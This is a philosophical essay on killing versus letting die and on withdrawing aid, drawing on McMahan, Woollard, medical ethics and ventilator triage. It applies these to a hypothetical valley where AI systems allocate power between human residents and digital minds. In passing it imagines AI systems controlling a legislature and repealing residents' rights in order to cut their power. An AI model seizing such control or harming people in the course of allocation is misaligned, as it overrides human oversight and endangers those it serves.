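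The test protects digital minds in the same way. If the operator cut off some of the 200,000 minds already running on its 20 MW to supply more people, it would let those minds die, whereas an outsider who cut their power would kill them.

### Whether malice explains the contrast

The two cases differ in motive as well as in who provided the net, since the enemy wants the jumper dead and the firefighter wants to save lives. Rickless suspects that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, but perhaps the firefighter does kill, and we avoid saying so because we admire what he is trying to do.

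To remove this difference, Woollard gives the agent the same motive in both cases. A private citizen needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped at the top of another burning building. In one case he takes his own net from under the jumper, and in the other he takes a net that belongs to the jumper. Woollard thinks the citizen merely allows harm when he takes his own net, which is permissible, but does harm when he takes the jumper's, which is not. Since he is trying to save Violet both times, malice can't explain why only one of the acts is permissible.

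Woollard's pair of cases is a good reply to the claim that only motive matters, but it supports McMahan less than it might seem to. The two cases differ in who owns the net. In McMahan's original case, neither the enemy nor the jumper owned the net, and what mattered was who had provided it. Someone could therefore accept Woollard's judgements and conclude that what matters is who owns the net, rather than who provided it.

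Rickless's passer-by, who moves the firefighter's net to save five, is a harder case for McMahan. The passer-by neither provided the net nor owns it, so McMahan's test seems to make him a killer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan allows that people can act as a team, which explains why a second firefighter could move the net without counting as a killer. It is less clear that a stranger joins the team just by doing what the firefighters would have done. An outside agent who cuts the valley's line to save 100,000 existing digital minds is in much the same position as the passer-by. On McMahan's test, the agent kills the residents unless it somehow acts for the operator.

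Motives can also make letting die look like killing. Woollard imagines someone who removes his own net from under the jumper because he doesn't want the heat to damage its expensive frame. Many people would call this murder, though they wouldn't say the same if he had refused to put the net there in the first place. Woollard still classifies it as allowing harm, but she suggests that the distinction between action and inaction matters as well as the one between doing and allowing, and that the man's conduct is worse because he acts. If the operator cut off 10,000 people to save wear on a turbine, many would likewise call it murder, whatever McMahan's test implied. Woollard's suggestion would explain why, but it also means that the test omits something that affects how we judge withdrawals.

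### What counts as self-sustaining

McMahan says that aid is not always self-sustaining once the provider has nothing left to do. It can still be in progress, as long as the victim's survival depends on resources that "properly belong" to the provider. In the 1993 article he applied this to a life-support machine that "draws continuously on the provider's resources and exacts opportunity costs from him".

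Under McMahan's test, the verdict depends on ownership. If the operator gave the solar panels to the residents, taking them back is killing, but if it only lent them, they are still its resources and taking them back may be letting die. The two cases differ only in the agreement. A dispute over who owns the panels is therefore also a dispute over whether removing them is killing.

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object that this brings moral judgement into a distinction McMahan wanted to keep morally neutral, because saying that resources properly belong to someone means that he may rightfully use them. They suspect that McMahan calls some withdrawals letting die because he already thinks they are permissible. If so, the doctrine can't explain why they are permissible without circular reasoning.

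The objection is partly right. McMahan doesn't use permissibility to decide what counts as letting die, since he says that parents who starve their baby let it die and do something terribly wrong. The food they withhold could be entirely theirs. But "properly belong" is still a moral or legal notion, and the test depends heavily on it. In the valley, one of the main disputes would be whether the plant's output properly belongs to the AI systems.

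Persson and Savulescu propose a test that doesn't mention ownership. Roughly, someone lets something happen if it will happen unless he makes a change, and he decides not to make one. Taking away aid is a change, so anyone who does it causes the resulting death, even if the aid was his. They illustrate this with a man who keeps warm in a blizzard by feeding the fire in his shelter. If he walks out and freezes, he has withdrawn protection that he was providing and had to keep working to maintain, but he clearly hasn't just let himself die. He would have let himself die if he had stayed inside and stopped adding wood.

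Persson and Savulescu chose a case about someone's own death because most people don't think killing oneself is worse than letting oneself die, so moral judgement shouldn't distort the classification. The case is awkward for McMahan, but the man who leaves the shelter moves himself into the cold, while an operator that stops generating power leaves the residents where they are. Their proposal also makes the classification depend on engineering again, because an operator that sends a command to cut the power causes the residents' deaths, while one that lets the fuel run out only lets them die. Persson and Savulescu can accept this because they don't think the distinction matters morally, but someone who wants to use it to judge a diversion can't accept this so easily.

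Ownership also explains why McMahan's test may give the wrong verdict in Gallows. If the trapdoor belongs to the person who pulls the lever, keeping the man safe requires the continued use of that person's property. The protection then may not be self-sustaining, in which case opening the trapdoor would count as letting the man die. If the owner also put the noose around the man's neck, McMahan can say that the owner created the danger and so kills him. That reply fails if someone else put the noose on him and the owner only pulls the lever.

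McMahan's discussion of fish suggests another reply. Suppose someone hatches a fish in his own aquarium and then takes it out of the water. McMahan's view implies that the owner lets the fish die, and McMahan tentatively accepts this, though he admits the case is murky. One source of doubt is that we may not think supplying the water keeps the fish alive, just as we don't think a man with a pond on his land provides life support for the fish in it. Perhaps we don't think the owner of a floor keeps alive the people who stand on it either. If the trapdoor isn't aid, opening it can't be withdrawing aid.

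Persson and Savulescu develop this point by imagining that a fish from the sea has slipped into the aquarium. They say McMahan must hold that an owner who empties the tank kills this fish but lets the others die. McMahan would distinguish them because the fish from the sea could once live without the owner's help.

In the valley, a plant that burns fuel every second to keep people warm seems to be providing aid, as the respirator does. The land under the houses seems more like the pond, even if the AI systems own it. If the systems collapsed that land to reach ore, it would be very strange to say that they had only stopped supporting the residents. McMahan's test gives the right answer here only if we already know which things count as aid, and he concedes that the idea of providing aid is vague enough to leave large gray areas.

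Machines add a further problem because they all eventually need repairs. If the operator still services the panels it gave the residents, it is unclear whether the gift is complete. McMahan's definition refers to the chance that the victim will die "within a certain period", but doesn't say how long the period is. If the panels would run for eight years without servicing, the residents don't depend on the operator this winter, but they do over twenty years. It seems reasonable to judge each act by what it takes away. Removing the panels today would take away eight years of power that needed nothing more from the operator, which looks like killing, while refusing to service them would only withhold future help.

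### McMahan's doubt about the distinction

The distinction between killing and letting die might matter less than people think, even if McMahan has drawn it in the right place. In the abstract of *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, he calls his aims "partly constructive and partly skeptical". He wanted to answer the objection that the distinction doesn't fit our intuitions, but he also suggested that those intuitions may seem less well grounded than we would like once we see where they come from.

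On the article's last page, McMahan says it is hard to believe that how an agent is involved in an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself. He imagines a choice between killing one person to save two and allowing the two to die. If the agent refuses to kill, one more person dies than otherwise would, and that person loses everything good in the rest of his life. McMahan asks whether it is credible that how someone acts on a single occasion matters more than that whole life.

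This doubt is stronger in the valley case if the 100,000 extra minds already exist and will die without power. Sparing the residents would then lead to 90,000 more deaths than killing them, and a defender of the doctrine has to say that how the operator acts matters more than those lives. If the minds don't exist yet, McMahan's question doesn't arise in the same form.

One possible answer, which McMahan suggests in his 2002 book, is that killing a person may involve a kind of disrespect that letting her die does not. What counts as disrespect may depend partly on convention, as it does with ordinary manners, so killing might be disrespectful in this way simply because nearly everyone regards it as such. McMahan thinks this could hold even if the belief that killing is worse originally arose for reasons unrelated to its truth.

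Persson and Savulescu reply that respect for persons can't be the whole explanation. Newborn babies lack self-consciousness, so they are not yet persons in the relevant sense, but most people still think it is worse to kill them than to let them die. If respect for persons were the only basis for the distinction, it would protect the adults in the valley but not their babies. It would also protect any self-conscious digital minds, so an outsider who cut off their power would need the same special justification as one who cut off the adult residents.

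## When a resource belongs to the person who uses it

McMahan presents his test as being about who provided the aid, but its verdicts often depend on who owns the aid. Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) makes something close to ownership central. On her account, someone who removes a barrier merely allows harm if the barrier was his own, and does harm if it belonged to the victim.

### The Drive-Away cases

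Woollard compares two cases, the first of which she used against Barry and Øverland. In both, Victor is trapped in the path of a boulder, and a car is shielding him. Bob will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital immediately, so he drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. The car is Victor's in the first case and Bob's own in the second. Bob makes the same movements for the same reason in both, but Woollard thinks the ownership of the car matters. If Bob takes Victor's car, she thinks he does harm, which he may not do even to save his own life. If he takes his own car, she thinks he merely allows Victor's death, and may leave.

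Her explanation builds on Foot's idea of a harmful sequence. Some of the facts that a death depends on are part of the sequence, while others are only background conditions. The boulder's rolling downhill is part of the sequence that kills Victor, but the lack of a wall on the slope is a background condition. An agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if all the relevant facts about it are background conditions.

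Woollard calls a fact "substantial" if it can be part of a sequence. Substantial facts are mostly positive, meaning facts that something is the case, and non-substantial facts are negative. One way to tell positive facts from negative ones, which she borrows from Bennett without fully endorsing, is by how much they narrow down the possibilities. "The car is in the boulder's path" puts the car in one small area, whereas "the car is not in the boulder's path" is true if the car is anywhere else. The absence of a barrier is a negative fact, so it is normally a background condition rather than part of a sequence.

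Bob's driving away is a positive fact, but it contributes to Victor's death only by leaving the boulder's path empty. If the boulder had been too big for the car to stop, Bob's driving away would have made no difference to Victor. The empty path is a background condition, and anything that matters only through a background condition is also one, so Bob merely allows harm when he takes his own car.

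When the car is Victor's, its absence becomes "relatively substantial", which means that it is part of the sequence that leads to Victor's death but still only a background condition for other sequences, such as the growth of plants the car had shaded. Woollard says this is because, by default, other people leave alone the property we are using.

In the valley, the command to cut off the houses affects the residents only by leaving them without power, so they would survive if they had another supply. Whoever sends the command therefore kills them if the power belonged to them, but an operator that cuts off its own power lets them die. On this account, taking the residents' generators is doing harm, which avoids the problem Foot's account had with that case.

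Woollard's 2015 book extends the rule. According to Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, the absence of a barrier is also relatively substantial if the barrier belongs to a third party who has legitimately authorised it to protect the victim, or if the victim has a claim to the barrier that does not depend on need. This explains why the enemy in Burning Building does harm by taking a firefighter's net. Similarly, if a charity owned the valley's plant and had set aside 10 MW for the houses, an AI operator that sent that power elsewhere would do harm, even though the residents never owned it.

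The book also treats a negative fact as substantial if it contradicts what people normally presuppose. If someone removes the oxygen from a room, the absence of oxygen is part of the sequence that kills the person inside. This might help the residents, who presuppose every evening that the heating will stay on. But Blair objects that people's expectations can change without affecting who does harm. In a war where oxygen-removing bombs have become common, nobody is surprised when people suffocate, yet whoever sets off the bomb still kills them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing and Allowing Harm* gives another example, in which an astronaut sucks the air out of a cave on Mars to kill an enemy trapped there. He clearly does harm, even though hardly anyone expects to find air on Mars.

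Whether the power belonged to the residents is a better test than whether people expected it to stay on, because the answer doesn't change when cut-offs become common. If expectations decided the matter, an operator who cut off the first valley might have killed its residents, while one who cut off the hundredth would only have let people die, because by then people would expect cut-offs.

### Belonging and imposition

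Woollard holds that a thing belongs to a person if it is his in a way that gives him a privileged say over its current use. This moral notion of belonging requires less than legal ownership. If Bob rents or borrows a car from a neutral third party, it belongs to him for the time being, even though he can't sell it and has to return it.

When something belongs to you, you have two protections. Other people may not take, use or damage it just because they need to, and you don't have to let them use it whenever that would make the world better. Neither protection is absolute. A garden can still be yours if the council may dig it up to maintain public utilities, and a car can still be yours if you have to use it to drive someone with a heart attack to hospital. Belonging also doesn't give you a general right to have others protect what is yours. If it suddenly rains and the person next to you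 has a spare umbrella, he doesn't infringe your authority over your body by keeping the umbrella.

She links these protections to two kinds of imposition. Causal imposition occurs when someone's behaviour affects what belongs to another person through a sequence of substantial facts. Normative imposition occurs when morality requires someone to make a substantial fact about his body or resources true for another person's sake. A driver who hits a pedestrian imposes on her causally. If he were morally required to swerve into a tree to save her from some other danger, her need would impose on him normatively.

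The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing limits both kinds, since it makes doing harm hard to justify and often permits people to allow it. If allowing harm to a person's body were just as wrong as doing it, everyone else would have to use their own bodies to protect his, and he would have to use his to protect theirs. Woollard argues that nobody's body would then really belong to them. This answers Howard-Snyder's complaint that Quinn hadn't shown what was special about rights against harm.

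If the 10 MW belongs to the residents, the operator imposes on them by redirecting it. Running ten digital minds for each resident probably wouldn't justify this, because she thinks it wrong to harm one person even to save several others from the same harm. If the power belongs to the operator, requiring it to keep supplying the residents would impose on the operator. It could still have a duty to do so, since she believes that people must sacrifice a lot in emergencies right in front of them and make regular, moderate contributions to aid. Ten megawatts is more than a moderate contribution for this plant, since it is a third of the output, but it would be only about 0.03% of the output of an economy with 30 GW.

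Frances Kamm looks instead at what the victim would have had without the agent's help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says two features can make letting someone die more acceptable than killing him. The victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and the alternative is to interfere with the agent. People have a stronger claim, relative to the agent, to what they have independently of the agent's current efforts. On this view, residents who depend on the plant lose only what they would have had through its help, while residents with their own generators lose something they would have had without it.

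Kamm thinks some killings share these features, which makes them morally equivalent to letting die. Reed and Hershenov (2026), in *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, use her idea to explain why many opponents of abortion treat it less severely than infanticide, since the fetus could not have survived without the woman's support. They are replying to Kingma and Woollard (2024), who argue in *Can You Do Harm to Your Fetus?* that a pregnant woman who affects her fetus through her own body often doesn't count as doing harm, because her body is a barrier that protects the fetus. Reed and Hershenov think harming someone who depends on you can still be seriously wrong.

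A commenter in the same discussion imagines someone who poisons an enemy through a transfusion he is giving to keep the enemy alive. The enemy loses only life that the poisoner's help gave him, so Kamm's first feature is present. But the poisoner could avoid poisoning the enemy without anyone interfering with him, because he could stop the transfusion instead. Similarly, if the plant also supplied the valley's water, the residents' dependence on the plant might make it easier to justify stopping the supply, but it wouldn't make it easier to justify poisoning the water.

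### How supplied resources become the recipient's own

People can live on a resource for a long time without it belonging to them. In a variation on McMahan's Impoverished Village, Woollard imagines that the interest on a man's bank account goes to the village each month, and that the villagers have lived on it for over a year. The man doesn't have to do anything to keep the payments coming, and they are already keeping the villagers alive. Unless McMahan appeals to who owns the money, his conditions seem to imply that the man would kill the villagers by stopping the payments. Woollard thinks the man would only be allowing them to die, because the money is still his, though he may owe them some notice.

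If the man had given the villagers the whole account, taking the money back would be doing harm. An operator that keeps the plant and sends power to the houses is like the man who keeps the account and gives away the interest. The residents own the electricity already in their batteries, but not the electricity the plant will produce tomorrow. If the operator signed over a third of the plant to them, the power might reach them just as before, but redirecting it would now take something they owned.

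The residents can also have a claim to resources they borrow. If they had borrowed solar panels from a neighbouring town, the panels would belong to them for the purposes of Woollard's test, and an operator that took the panels would do harm. The case is less clear if the operator lent the panels, but taking them back before the agreed date would at least override the say over the panels that it had given the residents.

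Wages and purchases are simpler cases. Woollard's examples are money that arrives in a bank account on payday and a car that someone buys with his savings. Residents who earned their electricity by working at the plant, or who bought charged batteries, have a claim to that electricity that doesn't depend on need.

A case is harder to classify when the residents have paid for electricity that the operator has not yet generated. If a lifeguard stays in his chair while swimmers who have paid him drown, it seems natural to say that he lets them die, even though he owed them help. A claim to someone's future services seems different from a claim to a thing that already exists. An operator that sells a year's electricity and stops generating it after a month may therefore be cheating the residents and letting them die, whereas one that takes back batteries it sold them kills them.

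A pension that people paid into during their working lives is much like wages they agreed to receive later, while one that a government funds from general taxation and can end by a vote looks more like continuing aid. The law alone doesn't settle whether a pension belongs to its recipients, because belonging is a moral notion. This matters in the valley because AI systems might control the legislature. If only the law counted, they could turn a killing into a case of letting die by repealing the residents' right to power the day before cutting it off.

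A legal right to 1 kW for every resident, rich or poor, meets the requirement that a claim not depend on need. Oddly, a legal safety net for people who would otherwise freeze might not, because it gives them power on the basis of need. One could reply that their claim comes from the law's promise and that need only determines who qualifies, but it is unclear whether that is enough for the power to belong to them.

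Using the interest for a year gave the villagers no claim to the account, and twenty years of use probably wouldn't have either. But Woollard treats an unclaimed natural resource as the victim's if the victim is obviously using it. Many legal systems draw a similar distinction, since people can gain rights to land by using it openly for years, but generally not if the owner gave them permission. Residents who heat their houses from an unowned hot spring would therefore have a stronger claim to the heat than residents who have received free power from the plant for just as long would have to that power.

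### Pacemakers and the body

A person's body belongs to her more securely than anything else does. Woollard points out that a person can't transfer this relationship to anyone else, and that her body remains hers for as long as she lives, whatever relationship others have to it. A device that becomes part of her body might therefore be hers no matter who supplied it. Doctors and ethicists have debated this question about pacemakers, which regulate the heartbeat. *Heartbeats, Burdens, and Biofixtures* (2021) quotes an estimate that more than 4.5 million people worldwide have one.

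When a doctor withdraws a ventilator at a dying patient's request, ethicists usually say that she lets the patient die. *Heartbeats, Burdens, and Biofixtures* argues that a pacemaker is different because it is a "biofixture", a part of the patient in a way that some other life-sustaining treatments are not. On this view, deactivating a pacemaker in a patient who depends on it is more like active euthanasia than like withdrawing treatment. *Ethical Considerations of Patients with Pacemakers* disagrees. It finds no ethical or legal difference between withholding a pacemaker and deactivating one, and adds that respect for the patient's autonomy applies equally to devices inside and outside the body.

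Doctors seldom have to settle the question. Resuscitation Council UK's *Cardiovascular implanted electronic devices in people towards the end of life* (2020) advises that it is very rarely appropriate to consider deactivating a pacemaker in end-of-life care unless the patient asks. Most decisions about deactivation concern implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms.

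Being inside the body may not be enough to make a device part of it. In *Experts create hospital policies on ethics of deactivating ICDs*, the bioethicist Daniel Sulmasy says that an implanted defibrillator isn't part of the patient in the way a transplanted heart would be. He argues that the medical team controls it, its energy comes from an external source, and it doesn't grow or interact with the rest of the body. In 2010, the Heart Rhythm Society used similar criteria to describe treatments that literally become part of the patient, such as a kidney transplant.

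By these criteria, the valley's power supply is clearly not part of the residents, since the operator controls it and the energy comes from outside. A medical implant that a resident charges from the mains is a mixed case. Switching it off by remote signal would interfere with something inside her body, but no longer supplying the electricity to charge it would only withhold something from outside.

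The pacemaker debate is also a limited guide because it mostly concerns patients who want the device switched off. Suppose instead that a hospital switched off a patient's pacemaker against her wishes and gave it to someone who would benefit more. On Woollard's account, this would be doing harm even if the pacemaker wasn't part of the patient's body, because it could still belong to her. It would probably also count as doing harm on McMahan's test, at least until the battery needed replacing, because the pacemaker was already keeping her alive without further help from the hospital.

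### The circularity objection

Persson and Savulescu complained that McMahan's appeal to ownership brought moral judgement into a distinction that was supposed to be neutral. The complaint is more serious for an account that makes belonging central. Applied to the valley, it goes as follows:

1. The dispute is about whether the residents or the digital minds should have the 10 MW.
2. On Woollard's account, whether redirecting the power does harm or allows it depends on whom the power belongs to.
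3. To say that the power belongs to the residents is to say that they have a privileged say over its use.
4. If they have a privileged say over its use, then they should have it, unless something overrides their say.
5. So anyone who classifies the diversion as doing harm has already taken the residents' side, and can't use the classification to support that side.

Woollard accepts the second premise and thinks it is as it should be. In her view, the distinction between doing and allowing is about whether one person intrudes on another, which depends on whom the affected things belong to. She also holds that whether a resource belongs to someone depends on some relationship to it other than need. Bob and Victor will both die without the car in the boulder's path, but we can tell whose it is by finding out who bought it, without first deciding which of them should have the use of it.

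This is a good reply to anyone who argues for the digital minds from need or efficiency. Even if one kilowatt would keep ten minds alive, a receipt can still show that the residents bought it. That would establish that redirecting the power is doing harm, and so how strong the argument for the digital minds has to be, though not that the residents should keep the power. Woollard argues separately that doing harm is worse because people need protection from imposition. She doesn't make it worse by definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns would answer the moral question trivially.

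The reply is less helpful when people disagree about who owns what. Woollard sees it as a virtue that her account doesn't depend on a particular theory of what belongs to us, and she says that disputes over doing and allowing often come down to disputes over belonging. For example, when rich countries negotiate trade agreements that harm the global poor, she thinks their conduct looks more like doing harm if the poor have a claim, not based on need, to the protections the agreements remove. If the rich countries have such a claim, it looks more like merely allowing harm.

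People would probably also disagree about who owns the valley's power plant. It might belong to AI systems if they built it and things belong to whoever made them, or to human investors if things belong to whoever paid for them. An equal division wouldn't depend on need either, but it would give each of the valley's 210,000 residents and digital minds about 143 W, which is enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a resident. Someone who chooses between these theories based on who would get the electricity is reasoning in the way the circularity objection describes.

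### Whether digital minds can have belongings

Woollard's account also applies to digital minds if they can have belongings. If the 200,000 minds already running in the valley had bought their 20 MW, someone who took that power to supply more people would be doing harm, just as someone who took the residents' generators would.

Her reasons for thinking that people's bodies belong to them could apply to some digital minds. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one reason is that people understand themselves as profoundly connected to their bodies. Another is that they could not choose their own ends and pursue them over time if they always had to use their bodies for the greater good. A digital mind with plans of its own needs a computer for much the same reason. But it might be able to move to another computer overnight, and a different mind could then use the old one. In that respect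 a computer is more like a rented house than a body, although a mind that lost its computer and had no other to move to might die.

Other digital minds might have feelings but no plans or sense of self. Woollard contrasts harming people with harming things that can't have belongings, such as rare trees. Destroying a rare tree is wrong because the loss is bad, so destroying one to save several others is permissible, but killing one person to save several isn't, because people have authority over what belongs to them. Digital minds that couldn't have belongings might be more like the trees in this respect. Their welfare would matter, but they would lack one of the residents' protections against being sacrificed for a greater total good.

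Minds that don't exist yet can't own anything, so if the 100,000 extra minds are only planned, the power can't belong to them, however good their lives would be. Only the operator or someone else who already exists can have a claim to it that competes with the residents' claim.

The operator might not be a digital mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's point that some reasons for the doctrine focus on the victim's moral status, and these arguably apply to machines as well as people. Reasons that focus on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience. If the system that runs the plant has no experiences or interests, the residents' needs can't intrude on its life. It could still violate their rights by killing them, but it would have no claim of its own to be free to let them die.

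## Taking a shared resource from one user to give to another

Suppose the valley's plant is a public utility, and the AI systems only decide where its power goes. The power doesn't belong to the residents in particular or to the AI systems, so ownership no longer quickly settles whether diverting it does harm or withdraws aid.

Hospitals face a similar problem when they run short of ventilators. In *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?*, Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020) imagine John, who is 75 and has spent two weeks on a ventilator with COVID-19. His chance of survival is below 10%. Arthur, who is 55 and otherwise healthy, then arrives and will need a ventilator for about a week. His chance of survival is above 50%. No other ventilator is free in the region, so the doctors can treat Arthur only by taking John off his.

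### Whether the doctor kills the first patient

*On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* sets out the argument that switching off a ventilator is the decisive cause of the patient's death, whereas a doctor who never starts ventilation only refrains from intervening. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Robert Truog compare two patients who can't breathe for themselves because of the same disease. One comes off the ventilator and dies, while the other stays on it and lives. Miller and Truog think it incoherent to say that the disease, rather than the withdrawal, caused the first patient's death.

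Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, replies that an act may "cause death" in the sense that the person would otherwise have lived, or in the sense that it counts as doing harm rather than allowing it. Switching off the ventilator clearly causes death in the first sense. So does writing a do-not-resuscitate order for a patient whom doctors could have revived, but even Miller and Truog don't think this breaks the rule against doctors killing patients. The rule must therefore concern doing harm, and comparing the two patients doesn't show that the doctor does harm by switching off the ventilator.

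Bronner thinks that a doctor who stops treatment merely stops preventing a death, and so allows it. He admits that this depends on which analogy is right. Withdrawing treatment might be like taking your hand from under a drowning swimmer's head, or like hauling her ashore and throwing her back in. Diverting electricity seems closer to taking the hand away, because a plant has to generate the electricity every second.

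Bronner mainly has in mind patients who ask to come off a ventilator, and John hasn't asked. For withdrawal without consent, he offers two possibilities. The doctor may wrongfully let the patient die, even if the law treats this as homicide. Or she may be like an intruder who interferes with the treatment the rest of the hospital is providing, in which case she kills the patient.

If the hospital's policy tells her to move the ventilator, the first description fits better, since the hospital is ending its own aid through her. If she moves it on her own initiative because she prefers Arthur, she looks more like the intruder. This reasoning depends on what Bronner calls the "collectivist assumption", that whether an individual kills or lets die can depend on what her group is doing. He isn't sure it is true. Without it, a doctor who turned off a machine her colleagues were running might count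 as killing the patient, even if the patient had asked her to.

English law reaches a similar result in another way. Cameron and his co-authors cite the *Bland* case, in which Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that switching off a ventilator was a positive act but treated it as part of an omission to ventilate. This doesn't make it lawful to take John's ventilator, because a doctor has a duty to her patient and can murder by omission. Hanser and Hall put removing a protection in a category of its own, so for them moving the machine would be neither killing nor letting die.

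### Whether stopping is worse than not starting

In *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* (2019), Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu defend the view that if doctors may withhold a treatment, they may also withdraw it, other things being equal. This "equivalence thesis" is about what doctors may do, so someone can accept it and still think, as Savulescu's earlier account with Persson implies, that the doctor kills John.

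Cameron and his co-authors argue that timing alone can't matter morally, so falling ill two weeks earlier shouldn't give John a stronger claim. They also point out that if doctors can't stop treatment, they will hesitate to start it. A hospital that uses all its ventilators and sometimes withdraws one will treat far more people than a hospital that never withdraws one and keeps a fifth of its ventilators in reserve. In the valley, if connecting a house created a permanent claim to power, a cautious allocator might likewise leave some houses unconnected while power was plentiful.

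Lars Ursin thinks stopping a treatment is worse partly because patients build plans around it once it has begun. Wilkinson's group replies that an unconscious patient on a ventilator has made no such plans, and that if a patient had, other things would no longer be equal. The valley's residents, however, are awake and have arranged their lives around the power. The reply therefore preserves the thesis but doesn't settle how much the residents' plans should count.

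Wilkinson and colleagues recognise some exceptions. Taking back an artificial leg or a pair of glasses seems worse than never supplying it, because the patient may have come to own it. Removing an implant by force would also violate the patient's body. But they say a prescription doesn't give a patient a claim to future supplies of a drug, and that a patient in intensive care doesn't own the ventilator. Power from a public grid is much more like a prescribed drug than an artificial leg.

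A thought experiment by Daniel Sulmasy and Jeremy Sugarman tests whether already using a resource gives someone a claim to it. As *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?* describes it, infant twins, Prima and Secunda, have carbon monoxide poisoning with the same prognosis, and the hospital has only one ventilator. The staff toss a coin and connect Prima. Before the treatment has had any effect, the parents arrive and ask the staff to treat Secunda instead, because she cries less.

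If it seems wrong to switch, the reason may be that Prima won a fair draw and the parents have a poor reason for overturning it, rather than that she is already using the machine. It can't be that she is more likely to live. If the staff had instead connected Prima without noticing that she had a sister, tossing a coin a minute later would seem much less unfair. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* similarly reports that some members of the public who opposed moving ventilators said it would be unfair to someone who had already met the criteria for one. This suggests that current use matters partly because it shows that someone has already received the resource fairly.

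### What pandemic guidelines allowed

*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* reviewed 26 sets of state guidelines and found that 22 discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another. Fifteen recommended that a committee independent of patient care make the decisions.

In Britain, the advice conflicted. According to Cameron and his co-authors, the British Medical Association saw no ethical difference between withdrawing and withholding treatment. But the Medical Defence Union, which advises doctors on legal risks, told them not to withdraw treatment that was in a patient's interests unless a court had first ruled it lawful. In 2022, Germany banned withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* reports that the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law on 23 September 2025,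 but only because the federal government lacked the power to regulate triage. The court didn't decide whether moving a ventilator between patients is permissible.

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) were among the most detailed plans for rationing ventilators. The Task Force estimated that at the peak of a pandemic like the one in 1918, 18,619 patients would need ventilators and only 2,836 machines would be available, though it warned that this probably overstated the need. It aimed to save as many lives as possible, and considered only whether patients would survive the immediate illness. It rejected first come, first served because poorer people might reach hospital later.

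Under the New York rules, staff reassess each patient after 48 hours and again after 120. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) explains that a patient has to show enough improvement to keep the ventilator, and that the person deciding may not compare patients. John might therefore lose his ventilator because he wasn't recovering, but not because Arthur would benefit more. A South African proposal, *Prioritising ‘already-scarce’ intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, recommends telling patients on admission that ventilation is a time-limited trial. A patient who knows this has less reason to complain that the hospital has taken back something it gave him.

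The public seems fairly willing to accept reallocation. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues surveyed 763 people in the UK for *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020). When two patients arrived together and one had a clearly better chance of survival, between 72% and 93% chose to give that patient the ventilator. When the patient with the worse chance was already on the ventilator, between 58% and 86% would still move it to the other patient. If the chances were 49% and 51%, only 34% would move it to the patient with the better chance, and 37% preferred to toss a coin. The survey was an online questionnaire about imaginary patients, so the answers may not show how people would react to a real case.

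Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu report that, in surveys, many health professionals say withdrawing treatment is more serious than withholding it. But all the physicians interviewed for the German study favoured moving ventilators from one patient to another in an extreme shortage.

Reallocation meant to save lives may not do so. *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied New York's rules to the records of 674 patients from spring 2020. Of the patients who would have lost or never received a ventilator, 44.4% would have survived with one, compared with only 34.8% of the newly intubated patients who would have received a reallocated machine. If doctors can make such mistakes about survival, which they can later check, an allocator could easily make worse ones about the welfare of digital minds.

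### People who bring their own ventilators

Some disabled people use ventilators permanently. The Task Force estimated that New York's nursing homes and chronic care facilities had 1,902 ventilators, and it decided not to apply the triage rules there or in people's homes. Taking these ventilators might have saved more people overall, but none of the extra survivors would have been disabled. The Task Force concluded that such a policy "makes victims of the disabled".

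The protection ended if a ventilator user went to an acute hospital, where they would face the same assessment as everyone else and might lose the ventilator. The Task Force argued that letting these patients keep their machines would favour them over the general public. It conceded that the rule might deter them from seeking urgent care.

*Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* (Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin, 2020) argues that taking a patient's personal ventilator is a direct assault on her bodily and social integrity, and that guidelines should rule it out in every case. This objection fits the distinction between personal belongings and a shared supply. The ventilator a patient brings from home is like a resident's generator, while the one the hospital lends her is like power from the grid. The New York rule treated both machines alike once she was admitted.

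The disability rights group Not Dead Yet and others challenged New York's ventilator guidelines in court. Their *Complaint* (2020) relied on laws including the Rehabilitation Act and the Affordable Care Act. Joseph Fins, who helped write the guidelines, had defended them in The Hastings Center's *Disabusing the Disability Critique of the New York State Task Force Report*. According to a summary by Indiana CTSI, a medical research institute, he argues that they don't authorise anyone to commandeer the ventilators of chronic care patients. This answers the fear that officials would collect machines from nursing homes, but not the worry that patients could lose their ventilators if they went to hospital.

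The courts never settled the matter. In *Not Dead Yet v. Hochul* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the groups lacked standing to sue. Courthouse News reports that they hadn't shown an actual or imminent injury, especially since the guidelines were "voluntary and non-binding".

### When the plant can no longer supply everyone

None of these sources discusses digital minds, but we can apply their arguments to a shortage in the valley. Suppose the plant's output falls from 30 MW to 20 MW through nobody's fault, and the AI systems must disconnect 10 MW of demand or the grid will fail for everyone. They can cut off either all 10,000 residents or 100,000 of the 200,000 existing digital minds. Assume for now that a digital mind that loses power cannot be restored.

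Whichever group they cut off is already using the power, so current use can't settle the matter. If they act under the grid's rules, Bronner's reasoning suggests that they let that group die, but if they ignore the rules, they are more like the intruder in the hospital and kill it.

The shortage also makes disconnecting people easier to justify. Cameron's group discusses an English case in which the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins. The operation would kill one twin almost at once, but without it both would die within six months. Similarly, anyone disconnected in the valley would have lost power anyway when the grid failed.

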